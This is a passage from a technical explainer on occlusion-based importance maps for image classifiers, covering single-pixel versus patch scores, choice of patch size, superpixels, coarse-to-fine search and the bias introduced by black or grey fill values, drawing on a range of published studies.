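So a zero in an importance map can be the sum of many large effects that cancel. An effect of −3.5 in a model whose score always stays between 0 and 1 is also a reason not to treat these numbers as separate mechanisms inside a network. They are a way of dividing changes in the score among groups of pixels. Nobody can calculate them all for a photograph, because nine pixels already form 511 groups and each additional pixel roughly doubles the number.

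When a test removes patches, every pixel in a patch gets the patch's score. Deng and colleagues object that a pixel can therefore get credit for an interaction it has no part in.

### Why redundancy is common in images

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, as Ancona and colleagues note, so removing one pixel takes away little information. If one pixel of a white wall turns black, hundreds of others still show that the wall is white.

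A single pixel is also a tiny part of what a network processes at once. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), a study of importance maps for vision transformers, divides the network's input into 196 patches and removes those. If the picture is 224 × 224 pixels and the patches are equal squares, each patch is 16 × 16 pixels. A vision transformer typically begins by multiplying all the colour values in a patch by learned weights and adding up the products. One pixel is 1 of 256 in the patch, so if all of them contributed equally, blackening one would change the sums by about 0.4%.

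A small share only partly explains why single scores fail. If everything after the weighted sum were linear too, the 256 small scores would add up to the block's score, and the map would be faint but accurate. The scores fail to add up when later parts of the network respond nonlinearly, for example when a small loss leaves their output unchanged but a large one changes it a lot. Similar neighbours then make it likely that enough evidence remains after a small loss, as in the nine-pixel model.

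Similar pixels aren't necessarily redundant. A model's output could depend on only one of two identical pixels, in which case blackening that pixel would have the same effect as blackening both. For the pixels to be redundant, either one must be enough to support the model's prediction. Training on photographs probably encourages this, because objects appear in slightly different places and a pixel's exact position is rarely informative, but the extent will vary between networks. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) states that researchers usually score groups of pixels in images because removing individual pixels is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully and because scoring groups takes fewer classifier runs. However, Zintgraf and colleagues did find a measurable effect for single pixels in AlexNet.

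### No single set of scores fits every group

An importance map has one number per pixel, and readers add these numbers up when they judge a region. Ancona and colleagues defined a test of whether such sums are accurate, called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n on a picture if, for every set of n features, the sum of their importance values equals the drop in the class score when all n are set to zero together. Occlusion-1 always satisfies Sensitivity-1, because each of its values is the drop from setting one feature to zero. Some other methods, including Integrated Gradients, satisfy the condition when n is the total number of features. The values from Integrated Gradients always add up to the difference between the score of the picture and the score of the fill.

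Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. In a linear model, each feature contributes a fixed weight times its value. Removing several features removes the sum of their contributions, so the single values add up for any group, and all five methods give the same values. If the joint loss of some group differs from the sum of its single losses, a method can't satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and the condition for groups of that size, because Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's value to equal its single loss.

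The published proof relies at this point on the claim that every non-linear model contains a pair of features whose losses don't add up. The nine-pixel model is a counterexample. Removing any one, two or three of its pixels causes a loss of 0, and the losses first fail to add up with groups of four. Allowing groups of any size repairs the argument. For occlusion alone, the condition can also be weakened slightly, from linearity to the absence of interactions between pixels. For example, the losses add up for S = x₁² + x₂² because the model squares each pixel separately and never combines them.

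Since the problem lies in having one number per pixel, a cleverer method of choosing the numbers can't remove it. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study networks whose output is a sum of one contribution per feature, but the argument applies equally to importance maps. They add features to an empty input in every possible combination and compare each change in the target output with the sum of the contributions. For the conjunction S = x₁x₂ with contributions a₁ and a₂, adding either pixel alone should change the output by 0 and adding both should change it by 1. The total error is

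|a₁| + |a₂| + |1 − a₁ − a₂|

which is at least 1 for any choice of a₁ and a₂. Giving the pair a joint contribution of 1, which counts only when both pixels are present, reduces the error to 0.

You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for a sum of two products that share some of their features. They also prove that for a polynomial with m terms, m suitable groups are enough to reduce the error to zero. In their calculations, the bound grew roughly exponentially with the number of features, though the theorem doesn't establish that rate. They present the result as a limitation for data with correlated features, but their proof concerns features that are multiplied together in the output, which can happen whether or not those features are correlated in the data.

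The same conjunction shows that single-pixel occlusion isn't necessarily worse than other ways of giving each pixel a single value. If we start with both pixels and remove one or both, the total error is |1 − a₁| + |1 − a₂| + |1 − a₁ − a₂|, which again can't be less than 1. Occlusion gives each pixel a value of 1 and reaches this minimum, since it predicts the loss of either pixel exactly and is wrong by 1 about losing both. An equal split, with 0.5 for each pixel, also reaches it, with an error of 0.5 for each single loss and none for losing both.

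### Measuring how quickly the sums go wrong

A real picture has too many groups of pixels to test them all, so Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random groups per picture for each of several group sizes n, from 1 to about 80% of the features. They calculated the correlation across the 100 groups between the sum of a group's importance values and the actual drop in the class score, then averaged it over 1,000 samples from each dataset. The networks ranged from small classifiers of handwritten digits to Inception V3, a large convolutional network for ImageNet photographs.

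The correlation for Occlusion-1 fell steadily as n grew in all of their experiments, though in the simple networks it remained fairly high even for medium-sized groups. Ancona and colleagues concluded that Occlusion-1 is better at identifying the few most important features, while Integrated Gradients and similar methods are preferable for effects that involve many features. But in a very shallow network for judging film reviews, all the methods agreed, with nearly perfect correlations for almost every n, which suggests that the network treated each word almost independently of the others.

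Correlation is a lenient criterion because it measures whether groups with larger sums also tend to cause larger drops, but the sums needn't equal the drops. If every drop were exactly twice the sum, the correlation would still be perfect. Choosing pixels at random also mostly avoids some of the hardest cases. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, 100 random pixels contain on average only about 0.4 adjacent pairs, so tests on small groups provide little evidence about the redundancy of neighbours.

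Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, again using 100 random groups for each n and 1,000 pictures. When they removed scattered single pixels from pictures given to ResNet-50, the correlations for every method stayed within the lowest 10% of the scale, which made it hard to tell good methods from bad ones. When they removed tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, the correlations rose to as much as about 30% of the scale. Occlusion with 8 × 8 patches did much better than that for small n and was perfect at first, because its values are the measured losses from removing those same tiles. Once the removed area exceeded about 2,000 pixels, or some 30 tiles, their own method, which blocks information inside the network, gave the best results on both networks.

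This perfect start has the same cause as Occlusion-1's perfect score at n = 1. An occlusion map is exact for a single covered unit but less reliable when the scores of several units are added up. Larger tiles have the same problem at a larger scale.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes this correlation as a popular measure under the name "fidelity". A high fidelity value means little unless the group size is also given, because the same map can score perfectly for groups of one pixel and poorly for groups of a thousand.

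### The empty middle of a handwritten zero

Ancona and colleagues also illustrate the weakness of single scores with a convolutional network and a picture of a handwritten 0, which they mapped with both Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients. Only the Integrated Gradients map had high values in the empty space inside the ring. Human expectations are poor evidence about what a network uses, though a person might well prefer the Integrated Gradients map because a zero has nothing in the middle.

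To compare the maps, they removed pixels one after another without restoring them, starting with the pixel that had the highest value on the map. At first the score for "zero" changed faster when they followed the Occlusion-1 map. After about 20 removals, less than 3% of the 784 pixels, the Integrated Gradients order had the greater effect. They suggest that changing any single pixel in the middle matters little while the others are still empty, but changing several together lowers the score.

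The nine-pixel model reproduces this reversal. Integrated Gradients fades the whole picture in from the fill value to its final colours and averages each pixel's slope along the way. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's distance from the fill. In the model, the slope is 1/6 until the pixels reach two-thirds of their brightness and 0 after that, because the score has reached its ceiling. The average slope is 1/9, so each of the nine pixels gets a value of 0.11.

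| Pixels blackened | Actual loss | Predicted by single-pixel scores | Predicted by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Up to four removed pixels, the single-pixel scores are closer to the truth. From five onwards, Integrated Gradients is closer.

The figure of 20 pixels comes from one picture of a handwritten zero and one network, so it has no general significance. Pixel values in this experiment ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, so setting a pixel to zero turned it mid-grey, and "removing" pixels from the middle of the ring painted a grey area there. The grey marks themselves may therefore have caused part of the later drop. But people recognise a zero partly by its empty centre, so it is hard to separate the effect of adding grey marks from the effect of filling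 that centre.

### What a single-pixel score measures correctly

A single-pixel score measures exactly the effect of replacing that one pixel, which is the right quantity for some purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether one dead pixel in a camera could change a classifier's answer should blacken the pixels one at a time, because a method that spreads joint effects over many pixels would not answer that question.

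Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as the contribution of the covered part to the full picture, ignoring all other combinations of parts, whereas Shapley values average over all combinations. They add that occlusion gives an unbiased estimate of this average if the features outside the covered part are independent of those inside. For this to hold, the model must also treat the parts separately, because statistical independence is not enough. Two pixels may vary independently from picture to picture, but if the model multiplies their values, occlusion counts the product twice, once for each pixel.

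Pixels that each score zero may still matter together. To check, the experimenter covers the whole region in one additional classifier run and compares the loss with the sum of the single scores. The pixels interact if the two numbers differ, but they may also interact if the numbers agree, because the sum can be too low for some pixels and too high for others. For example, with S = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + x₃x₄ and four white pixels, the single scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, and blackening all four pixels also lowers S by 2. Covering the two pairs separately reveals the interactions, since each pair lowers S by 1, while the single scores add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

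## How large should the patch be, and what does a patch hide?

Covering a whole patch at once reveals joint effects that removing single pixels misses, but the experimenter has to choose the patch's size. If the patch is smaller than the feature the classifier uses, the rest of the feature stays visible and may be enough for recognition, so the score may hardly change. If the patch is much larger, it covers several features at once, and the drop in score can't show which of them mattered.

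The right size therefore depends on the size of the feature, which the experimenter often doesn't know beforehand. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, report that researchers commonly used patches of 5 × 5 pixels, 10 × 10 pixels or larger, depending on the size of the target and the available computing power. But a larger patch saves computing power only if the experimenter also moves it in larger steps.

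### A 30-pixel feature in a 224-pixel picture

The following example is illustrative, and its classifier is invented. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains one feature that matters, a square 30 pixels wide. The class score stays at 1 as long as at least half of the feature is visible. Below that it falls in a straight line, reaching 0 when nothing of the feature is left. If c is the share of the feature that the patch covers, then

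loss = max(0, 2c − 1)

The feature occupies rows and columns 97 to 126, counting from 0. The single-pixel patch moves one pixel at a time, and the larger patches move eight pixels at a time. Where patches overlap, the map averages their results, as usual.

| Patch width k | Runs | Largest loss from one patch | Width of the marked area | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,176 | 0 | none | Blank map, although the feature decides the answer |
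| 8 | 784 | 0 | none | Blank map |
| 32 | 625 | 1 | 48 pixels | Credits a margin of 9 pixels on every side |
| 96 | 289 | 1 | 176 pixels | Credits 62% of the picture, including any neighbouring objects |

An 8 × 8 patch covers at most 7% of the feature, so, like a single pixel, it fails completely to show where the feature is. The 32 × 32 patch can cover the whole feature and shows its location with some blur. The 96 × 96 patch produces the same maximum loss, but it would also give a high value to an irrelevant object 20 pixels from the feature.

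If the score instead fell in proportion to the covered area, an 8 × 8 patch inside the feature would cause a loss of 0.07, and its map would trace the feature to within a pixel. Small patches are better when the parts of a feature contribute separately, and they fail when the parts are redundant. Nobody can tell from the picture which case applies, so it makes sense to run at least two patch sizes and compare their maps.

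### Stride and overlap

Dividing the picture into tiles that don't overlap takes the fewest runs, only 49 with 32-pixel tiles, but the result then depends on where the tile borders fall. If the feature in the example moves 16 pixels to the right and 16 down, it sits where four tiles meet. Each tile covers a quarter of it, none of them lowers the score, and the map is blank. With a stride of 8, one of the overlapping patches covers the whole feature.

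Averaging the losses from overlapping patches lowers the values in the map. In the example, the best 32-pixel patch causes a loss of 1, but the averaged map peaks at only 0.24, because every pixel of the feature also belongs to many patches that covered too little of it. The 96-pixel patches reveal the same feature and cause the same maximum loss, but their map peaks at 0.70, which makes the feature look more important. Values from maps with different patch sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and the loss from a single patch is a better measure of how much a region matters.

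A patch's width in pixels is hard to interpret without the size of the picture. The pictures in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* are 32 × 32 pixels, so the 5 × 5 window spans about 16% of the picture's width, as much as a 35-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture. Because the pictures are so small, the window needs only 784 runs.

In the study, networks under strong pressure to use few layers had maps spread across the whole picture, while the maps of less restricted networks were concentrated on parts such as a dog's face. The window blurs the maps, but it was the same for all the networks, so it can't easily explain the difference. Accuracy is a more serious alternative explanation, because among networks of equal accuracy, those with fewer layers had only slightly more scattered maps.

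### Superpixels

Square patches ignore what is in the picture, and a square large enough to cover a dog's head usually covers some background as well. Superpixels follow the colours instead. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, combined them with several sizes:

1. Divide the picture into 2 superpixels.
2. Cover each superpixel in turn, using colours sampled to resemble the background at the picture's edges, and record the drop in probability. Replace negative drops with zero.
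3. Repeat with 4, 8, 16 and 32 superpixels.
4. Average the five maps.

This takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 runs, plus one for the untouched picture. Seo and colleagues report about 5 seconds per picture with GoogLeNet. The sliding window of Zintgraf and colleagues took 30 minutes on the same network.

In one photograph, a Samoyed and a dog of another breed each formed a single superpixel. Covering the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while covering the other dog or the grass had little effect. A square patch could not have given such a clear result, but the result depended on the segmentation. Seo and colleagues show that the maps change greatly with the number of superpixels. A coarse division worked well for a large violin, but the smaller Samoyed stood out only with 8 or more regions.

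Superpixel maps have crisp outlines, which makes them look more precise than they are. The outlines come from the segmentation program, which doesn't use the classifier. If a whole dog is one superpixel, the map gives all of it the same colour, even if the classifier only uses the face.

### Averaging over several sizes

A test can also combine squares of several sizes. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied networks that predict how people rate the authenticity of computer-generated pictures. The output is a rating instead of a class score, but the test works the same way. The researchers centred a square on a pixel, set the covered values to zero and recorded the drop in the rating. They did this with squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide, assigned the average drop to the central pixel, and then moved to the next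 pixel.

On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, this takes 3 × 50,176 = 150,528 runs per network. Re Depaolini and Hasson had 60 networks, ten versions of each of six designs. Running all 60 took about two hours per picture, so they did this for only a few pictures and otherwise used one version of each design. Much of the work was probably unnecessary, because a 65-pixel square that moves by one pixel still covers 98% of what it covered before. A stride of 8 pixels for this largest square would have avoided nearly a third of all runs with little loss of detail.

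The largest square usually has the most influence on the average of the three maps, because it covers 469 times as many pixels as the smallest and usually causes much larger drops. In the illustrative example, the 3-pixel and 17-pixel squares cause no drop, so the average is the 65-pixel map divided by three. Rescaling each map before averaging would give the small squares more weight, but it would also amplify their noise. Showing the maps side by side avoids having to choose a weighting and lets readers see at what size an effect appears.

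For most pairs of network designs, the average correlation between their maps was close to zero, although it was 0.35 for the two closely related VGG networks and above 0.5 on some pictures. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that the fine, unsmoothed detail of the maps may have lowered the correlations. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also made coarser maps by covering random combinations of up to 150 superpixels per picture, with 1,200 runs, and those agreed poorly too. Using several patch sizes evidently doesn't make a map valid for networks other than the one tested.

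### Splitting regions from coarse to fine

A sliding window spends most of its runs on regions that turn out not to matter. A coarse-to-fine search starts with a few large patches and divides only those that change the score. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, developed such a search for very large pictures:

1. Divide the picture into 4 × 4 squares, cover each in turn and record the change in the logit.
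2. Keep the squares whose change, up or down, is more than a quarter of the largest change at that level.
3. Divide each of these squares into four and test the four parts separately.
4. Repeat until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide or no square changes the score.
5. Cover 127 random combinations of larger patches to rank the regions that the search left undivided.

Steps 1 to 4 take at most

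runs = 17 + 4 × m × d

where m is the largest number of squares divided at any level and d is the number of times a square can be divided. For a picture 8,192 pixels wide, d is 8. If the search never divides more than ten squares at a level, it needs at most 337 runs, whereas testing every 8 × 8 tile of the same picture would take more than a million.

In tests with artificial pictures containing one target, the total number of runs, including the 127 random combinations, rose only from 168 at 256 pixels per side to between 188 and 222 at 8,192 pixels. The number of runs depends more on how scattered the evidence is than on image size. In another test at the larger size, the total was 201 runs with one target and 772 with sixteen.

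For a 224-pixel picture, the methods described so far compare as follows.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| 32-pixel tiles without overlap | 49 |
| 32-pixel patches with a stride of 8 | 625 |
| Superpixels at five scales | 62 |
| Squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels at every position | 150,528 |
| Coarse-to-fine search, dividing one square per level | 29 |

The low number in the last row comes with a risk that the search will miss the feature. In the illustrative example, the feature lies where four of the initial squares meet, each 56 pixels wide. None of them covers more than a quarter of it, so the score never changes and the search stops after 17 runs without finding anything. Danese and colleagues tested trained networks with targets placed where four squares meet. The search found the target every time, because covering part of it lowered the score enough. Real networks may therefore be more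 sensitive to partial covering than the invented classifier, at least for artificial patterns like these.

The search is meant for pictures like Danese and colleagues' scans of lymph-node tissue, which have between 1.0 and 5.5 billion pixels. The classifier cuts each scan into tiles of 224 × 224 pixels, and a single tile was the smallest region the search could reach. Danese and colleagues don't use the search on ordinary 224-pixel photographs, where random combinations alone gave better results.

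The score is how often a method ranked a tile with tumour above a nearby tile without it, and chance would give 0.5. On 45 scans with tumours, the search scored 0.949 with a median of 176 runs, and plain occlusion scored 0.625 with 50 runs. But plain occlusion used patches one-seventh as wide as the scan, so on the largest scan a patch was almost 16,000 pixels wide and spanned about 70 tiles. The result mainly shows that such a patch is far too coarse for small tumours.

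A fairer comparison gave both methods about the same number of runs on smaller pieces of tissue. On pieces 512 pixels wide, the search placed its highest value inside the tumour in 56.6% of cases, only about one percentage point more often than plain occlusion. At 2,048 pixels the difference was 26 points. The search's advantage therefore grows with the size of the picture, as would be expected if it comes from using runs where they are needed. The fill value seems to matter less here, because plain occlusion concentrated hardly any better on the targets when it used the same fill as the search.

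Using small patches everywhere did not solve the problem either. Danese and colleagues removed every tile separately with another classifier and ten tumour scans, which took a median of 18,299 runs. The highest-ranked tile contained tumour on every scan, but the ranking as a whole scored 0.561, close to chance, compared with 0.939 for the search. This is probably because a large tumour fills many tiles, so removing one leaves the others visible.

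A coarse-to-fine search can still need many runs, depending largely on its rule for dividing squares. An older method called HiPe divides every region whose value is above the midpoint between the lowest and highest values at its level. On 20 of the scans, it needed a median of 88,997 runs.

### What a patch still hides

Covering one eye with a patch doesn't lower the classifier's score if the other eye is enough for it to recognise the face. Making the patch larger doesn't help until it covers both eyes, but it then also covers the bridge of the nose, so the drop in score can't be attributed to the eyes alone. A coarse-to-fine search has the same weakness and may never divide the squares that contain the eyes.

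Danese and colleagues placed two or four copies of a target in artificial pictures. Plain occlusion, their own search method and two other removal methods each found between 29% and 70% of the copies. Something similar may happen in real tissue. On 41 scans with several separate tumours, the search method's top-ranked 5% of tiles touched only about half of the tumours, though the other removal methods did worse. Some of the missed tumours may have had no influence on the classifier, and this measurement can't distinguish that from redundancy.

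Covering two distant patches at once would show that either eye suffices, but the number of pairs grows quickly as the patches shrink. A 224-pixel picture has 1,176 pairs of 32-pixel tiles and 306,936 pairs of 8-pixel tiles. Testing a few suspected pairs, such as both eyes or both dogs, is much more practical.

Evidence for and against the class can also cancel within one patch, as in the model with weights of 0.4 and −0.4. In Zintgraf and colleagues' cockatoo photograph, a patch over the edge of the face could score close to zero because it covers both the face, which supports the class, and the white body, which counts against it. Larger patches are more likely to mix evidence in this way. This is especially harmful in a coarse-to-fine search, which never divides a square whose effects cancel. Seo and colleagues' method loses even more information, because it assigns zero both to regions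 that count strongly against the class and to regions the network ignores.

The map colours every pixel that belonged to at least one patch whose removal lowered the score, so it is easy to misread a high value for a patch as a high value for every pixel in it. In the illustrative example, the 32-pixel patches mark an area of 2,304 pixels, and 1,404 of them lie outside the feature. Covering any or all of those 1,404 pixels without covering the feature would leave the score unchanged.

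To find out which part of a high-scoring patch matters, the experimenter can cover each half separately. If covering one half causes nearly the whole drop and covering the other causes almost none, the important part is probably in the first half, and dividing that half again will narrow it down. If covering either half alone has little effect but covering the whole patch has a large one, the halves are redundant, and a smaller patch is unlikely to give a sharper map.

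## Does the score fall because of what was removed, or because of the black put in its place?

An occlusion test produces one number that combines the effect of losing what the patch hid with the classifier's response to the patch itself. How much each contributes depends on the picture, the classifier and the fill value.

### Black objects and two kinds of zero

Covering a black pixel with black changes nothing, so single-pixel occlusion assigns zero importance to every fully black pixel of a black cat on a white sofa, even if the classifier relies only on those pixels. A black patch over the edge of the cat can still lower the score because it hides the outline, but a patch entirely within black fur has no effect.

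This is a serious problem when darkness itself is the sign of a disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of manometry, which records pressure along the gullet. Low values there can mean that normal muscle contractions are missing, so a fill value of zero may match what the classifier should detect. They make the point about Integrated Gradients, but it also applies to occlusion tests, because both methods depend on the difference between a pixel and its fill value.

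Zero doesn't always mean black, however. Programs for ImageNet classifiers usually divide each colour value by 255, subtract the channel's average and divide by its standard deviation. The averages, as Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, note, are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue. The usual standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. For one orange pixel this gives:

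| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colour, 0 to 255 | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| What the classifier receives | 1.31 | 0.07 | −1.11 |
| Set to 0 before normalisation | −2.12 | −2.04 | −1.80 |
| Set to 0 after normalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the pixel to 0 before normalisation makes it black, while setting it to 0 afterwards makes it a slightly brownish grey (124, 116, 104). This choice can reverse the sign of the result. Black lowers this pixel's blue value by 0.70, while grey raises it by 1.11. If the class score rises steadily with blue, the pixel's blue value counts for the class with the black fill and against it with the grey. Grey also can't reveal the importance of objects that are already that shade.

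Agarwal and Nguyen's "zero image" is grey for this reason. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. It blackens the picture before any preprocessing, so its zero is black, not grey.

Black is sometimes a natural choice. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) used photographs of plants already cut out and placed on a black background. Blackening part of a leaf in these images produces a picture of a slightly smaller plant, which is close to what "removing" the leaf should mean. But blackening the background changes nothing, so the background scores zero whether or not the network uses it.

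### Separating the missing content from the fill

The loss measured by an occlusion test has two parts:

loss = S(x) − S(x with T covered) = effect of the missing content + effect of the fill

where

effect of the missing content = S(x) − S(x with nothing at T)

effect of the fill = S(x with nothing at T) − S(x with T covered)

Missingness bias is the effect of the fill, including both its colour and the shape of the hole. A convolutional network's filters slide over a complete grid and need a colour at every position, so "x with nothing at T" has no obvious meaning, and neither effect can be measured directly.

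*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses vision transformers to remove part of an image without putting anything in its place. A vision transformer turns each 16 × 16 pixel tile into a separate list of numbers, called a token, and attaches the tile's position to it. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a region can be removed by deleting its tokens, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

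### Black tiles and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues compared two networks of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They painted tiles black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the tokens of the same tiles for ViT-S, a vision transformer. They removed more and more of the 196 tiles in each picture, using three orders in separate tests, which were random, most salient first, and least salient first. They ranked the tiles with a ResNet-50 saliency map, which they describe as a rough guide to relevance.

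For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer whichever tiles were blackened. Its answers were crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling. ViT-S either kept its original answer or chose a reasonable one, such as sea slug.

The same thing happened on a larger scale. ImageNet's test photographs are spread evenly over the classes, so a network that relies on what remains of each picture should still spread its answers fairly evenly. When half of each picture was blackened at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's answers stayed roughly even. A photograph covered with black squares looks a bit like a crossword puzzle, so ResNet-50 was responding to a pattern that the experimenters had added.

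ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the least salient tiles were removed first. If those tiles really contributed little, losing their content can't explain the changes. This argument depends on the salience map being right, which is uncertain, but ViT-S kept its answers after the same tiles were removed.

Jain and colleagues then measured how closely the old and new labels were related when the answer did change. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, so a change from one breed of dog to another counts as small. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new answers were largely unrelated to the picture. ViT-S still gave related classes.

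This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so dropping the tokens doesn't account for the whole difference. When Jain and colleagues painted the tiles black for ViT-S too, it still had much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped the tokens. The transformer itself was evidently less sensitive to black tiles. ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception V3 behaved similarly to ResNet-50, so the problem isn't unique to that network.

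Another test covered people in 21,634 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection with several labelled objects per picture. Any area that overlapped the box around another object was left uncovered. Covering the people was more likely to change ResNet-50's answers about the other objects than ViT-S's. This test is closer to an ordinary occlusion experiment than one that uses scattered black tiles, although the absence of a person could also be a legitimate reason for a model to change its answer about, say, a surfboard.

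### The size and number of the patches

Jain and colleagues found the bias with every patch size they tried (14, 16, 28, 32 and 56 pixels), though it was weaker for very large patches. One likely reason is that large patches create less edge for the same covered area. Covering a quarter of a 224-pixel picture takes 49 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, with up to 3,136 pixels of border in total, or four tiles of 56 × 56 pixels, with at most 896. Four large squares also look less like a crossword grid. ResNet-50 was still strongly affected when 50 superpixels were blacked out instead of square patches.

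A sliding-patch test with 16 × 16 tiles covers about 0.5% of the picture at a time, while Jain and colleagues' additional examples have 75 black tiles, which cover 38%. The bias from the black is therefore probably smaller in an ordinary sliding-patch map than in these experiments or in other methods that cover many patches at once. But removing a single tile usually has a small effect too, so even a slight response to the black could change which tile ranks highest.

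LIME, one of these methods, covers random combinations of patches (1,000 in this study) and fits a weighted sum that predicts the logit from which patches are visible. Each patch's weight is taken as its importance. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, produced by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, and checked how many of the most important patches two colours had in common. For ResNet-50, the overlap was hardly better than for random selections, so a patch's measured importance depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of colour. ViT-S showed perfect agreement, but this is weak evidence because its patches were removed by dropping tokens, which involves no fill colour.

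In another test they removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the answer changed. For ResNet-50, its own LIME map did no better than the map from a second ResNet-50, the one from ViT-S or a random ranking. For ViT-S, its own map clearly did best. The test used black patches, and if black patches in any position change the answer quickly, the test can't be used to separate good maps from bad ones. The ResNet result therefore doesn't prove that its LIME maps were worthless. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against the maps.

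### Covered scans and the "healthy" answer

Transformers can have this problem too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer on brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue images. When they covered parts of the brain scans with black, the model's answers shifted towards "healthy". In one example, they covered only irrelevant regions and left the tumour fully visible, but the answer still changed from "tumour" to "healthy". The shift persisted when they did not cover the central patches, which were the most likely to contain a tumour.

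They measure the bias by how far the mix of answers shifts. If p_c is the share of untouched pictures that receive class c, and q_c is the share after random covering, then

bias = sum over all classes c of q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the shares stay the same. A shift from 50% tumour and 50% healthy to 10% tumour and 90% healthy gives 0.37.

The measure makes sense for ImageNet, where covering a picture at random favours no particular class. It is less suitable for scans, because covering a tumour removes the evidence that the scan is not healthy. Suppose half of the scans contain a tumour, each tumour fits within one patch, and the experimenter covers half of the patches at random. A perfect classifier that ignored the covered patches would call 75% of the scans healthy instead of 50%. The formula would give this classifier a bias of 0.13,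 even though the fill had no effect on it. The drift that remained when the central patches stayed visible is therefore more convincing than the overall shift.

Sridhar and colleagues also covered patches regardless of their original colour. Some patches in the brain scans were already black, so removing half of the patches changed less than half of the picture.

### Grey, noise and blur

Replacing black with a less conspicuous colour does not reliably remove the bias. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per picture and a different random colour for each pixel, and ResNet-50 showed much the same bias with all three. Sridhar and colleagues also report inconsistent results for the average colour. The average colour is closer to a typical pixel than black is, but a flat grey square with sharp edges is still rare in photographs.

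Conversely, Agarwal and Nguyen asked how much of the object remains after the fill. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran Inception V3 on the results.

| Filling of the bird-shaped hole | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

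The paper describes the blurred and grey pictures as three times more recognisable than those with a generated background. That is true of the blurred pictures, but the grey ones are only one and a half times as recognisable. The classifier's accuracy was lowest with noise, but that doesn't make noise the best fill, because it might push the classifier towards unrelated classes, as black tiles do. Low accuracy after removal can mean either that the object is gone or that the fill is disruptive.

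The grey result is probably partly due to the shape of the hole, since a bird covered in grey still looks like a bird on a branch. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) show in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a mask's outline can reveal the class. A square patch doesn't reveal the class this way, which is an advantage over superpixels and traced outlines.

Blur causes less bias because it keeps the colours and doesn't cover sharp boundaries with a flat block, but it also removes less information. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 pictures, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. Jain and colleagues could roughly guess the labels of fully blurred pictures by eye. If blurring a region leaves the score unchanged, the classifier may still be recognising the blurred object.

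Some recent experiments try to soften the edge instead. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) widens the blurred area by 4 pixels to avoid a sharp boundary around the object. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) describes soft-edged black windows that cover about a third of the picture. The researchers showed the same 600 covered pictures to vision-language models and to people and compared their descriptions. Comparing models with people helps identify regions that any viewer would need, but people know that a black window is an obstruction, and a model may not treat it as one.

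### Trying several fill values

No single colour is neutral for every picture, so an experimenter can repeat the test with several fills. If covering a region lowers the score whether the fill is black, white, grey or noise, the drop is less likely to be due to any one of them. Each additional fill requires another complete set of classifier runs, and the fills may share a fault, as these four do in leaving a visible square.

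Geiger and colleagues compared importance maps by removing pixels from pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, and the results varied with what replaced the pixels. They used the picture's average value, the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, or the average value at the same position in healthy scans. They found no criterion for deciding which result to trust.

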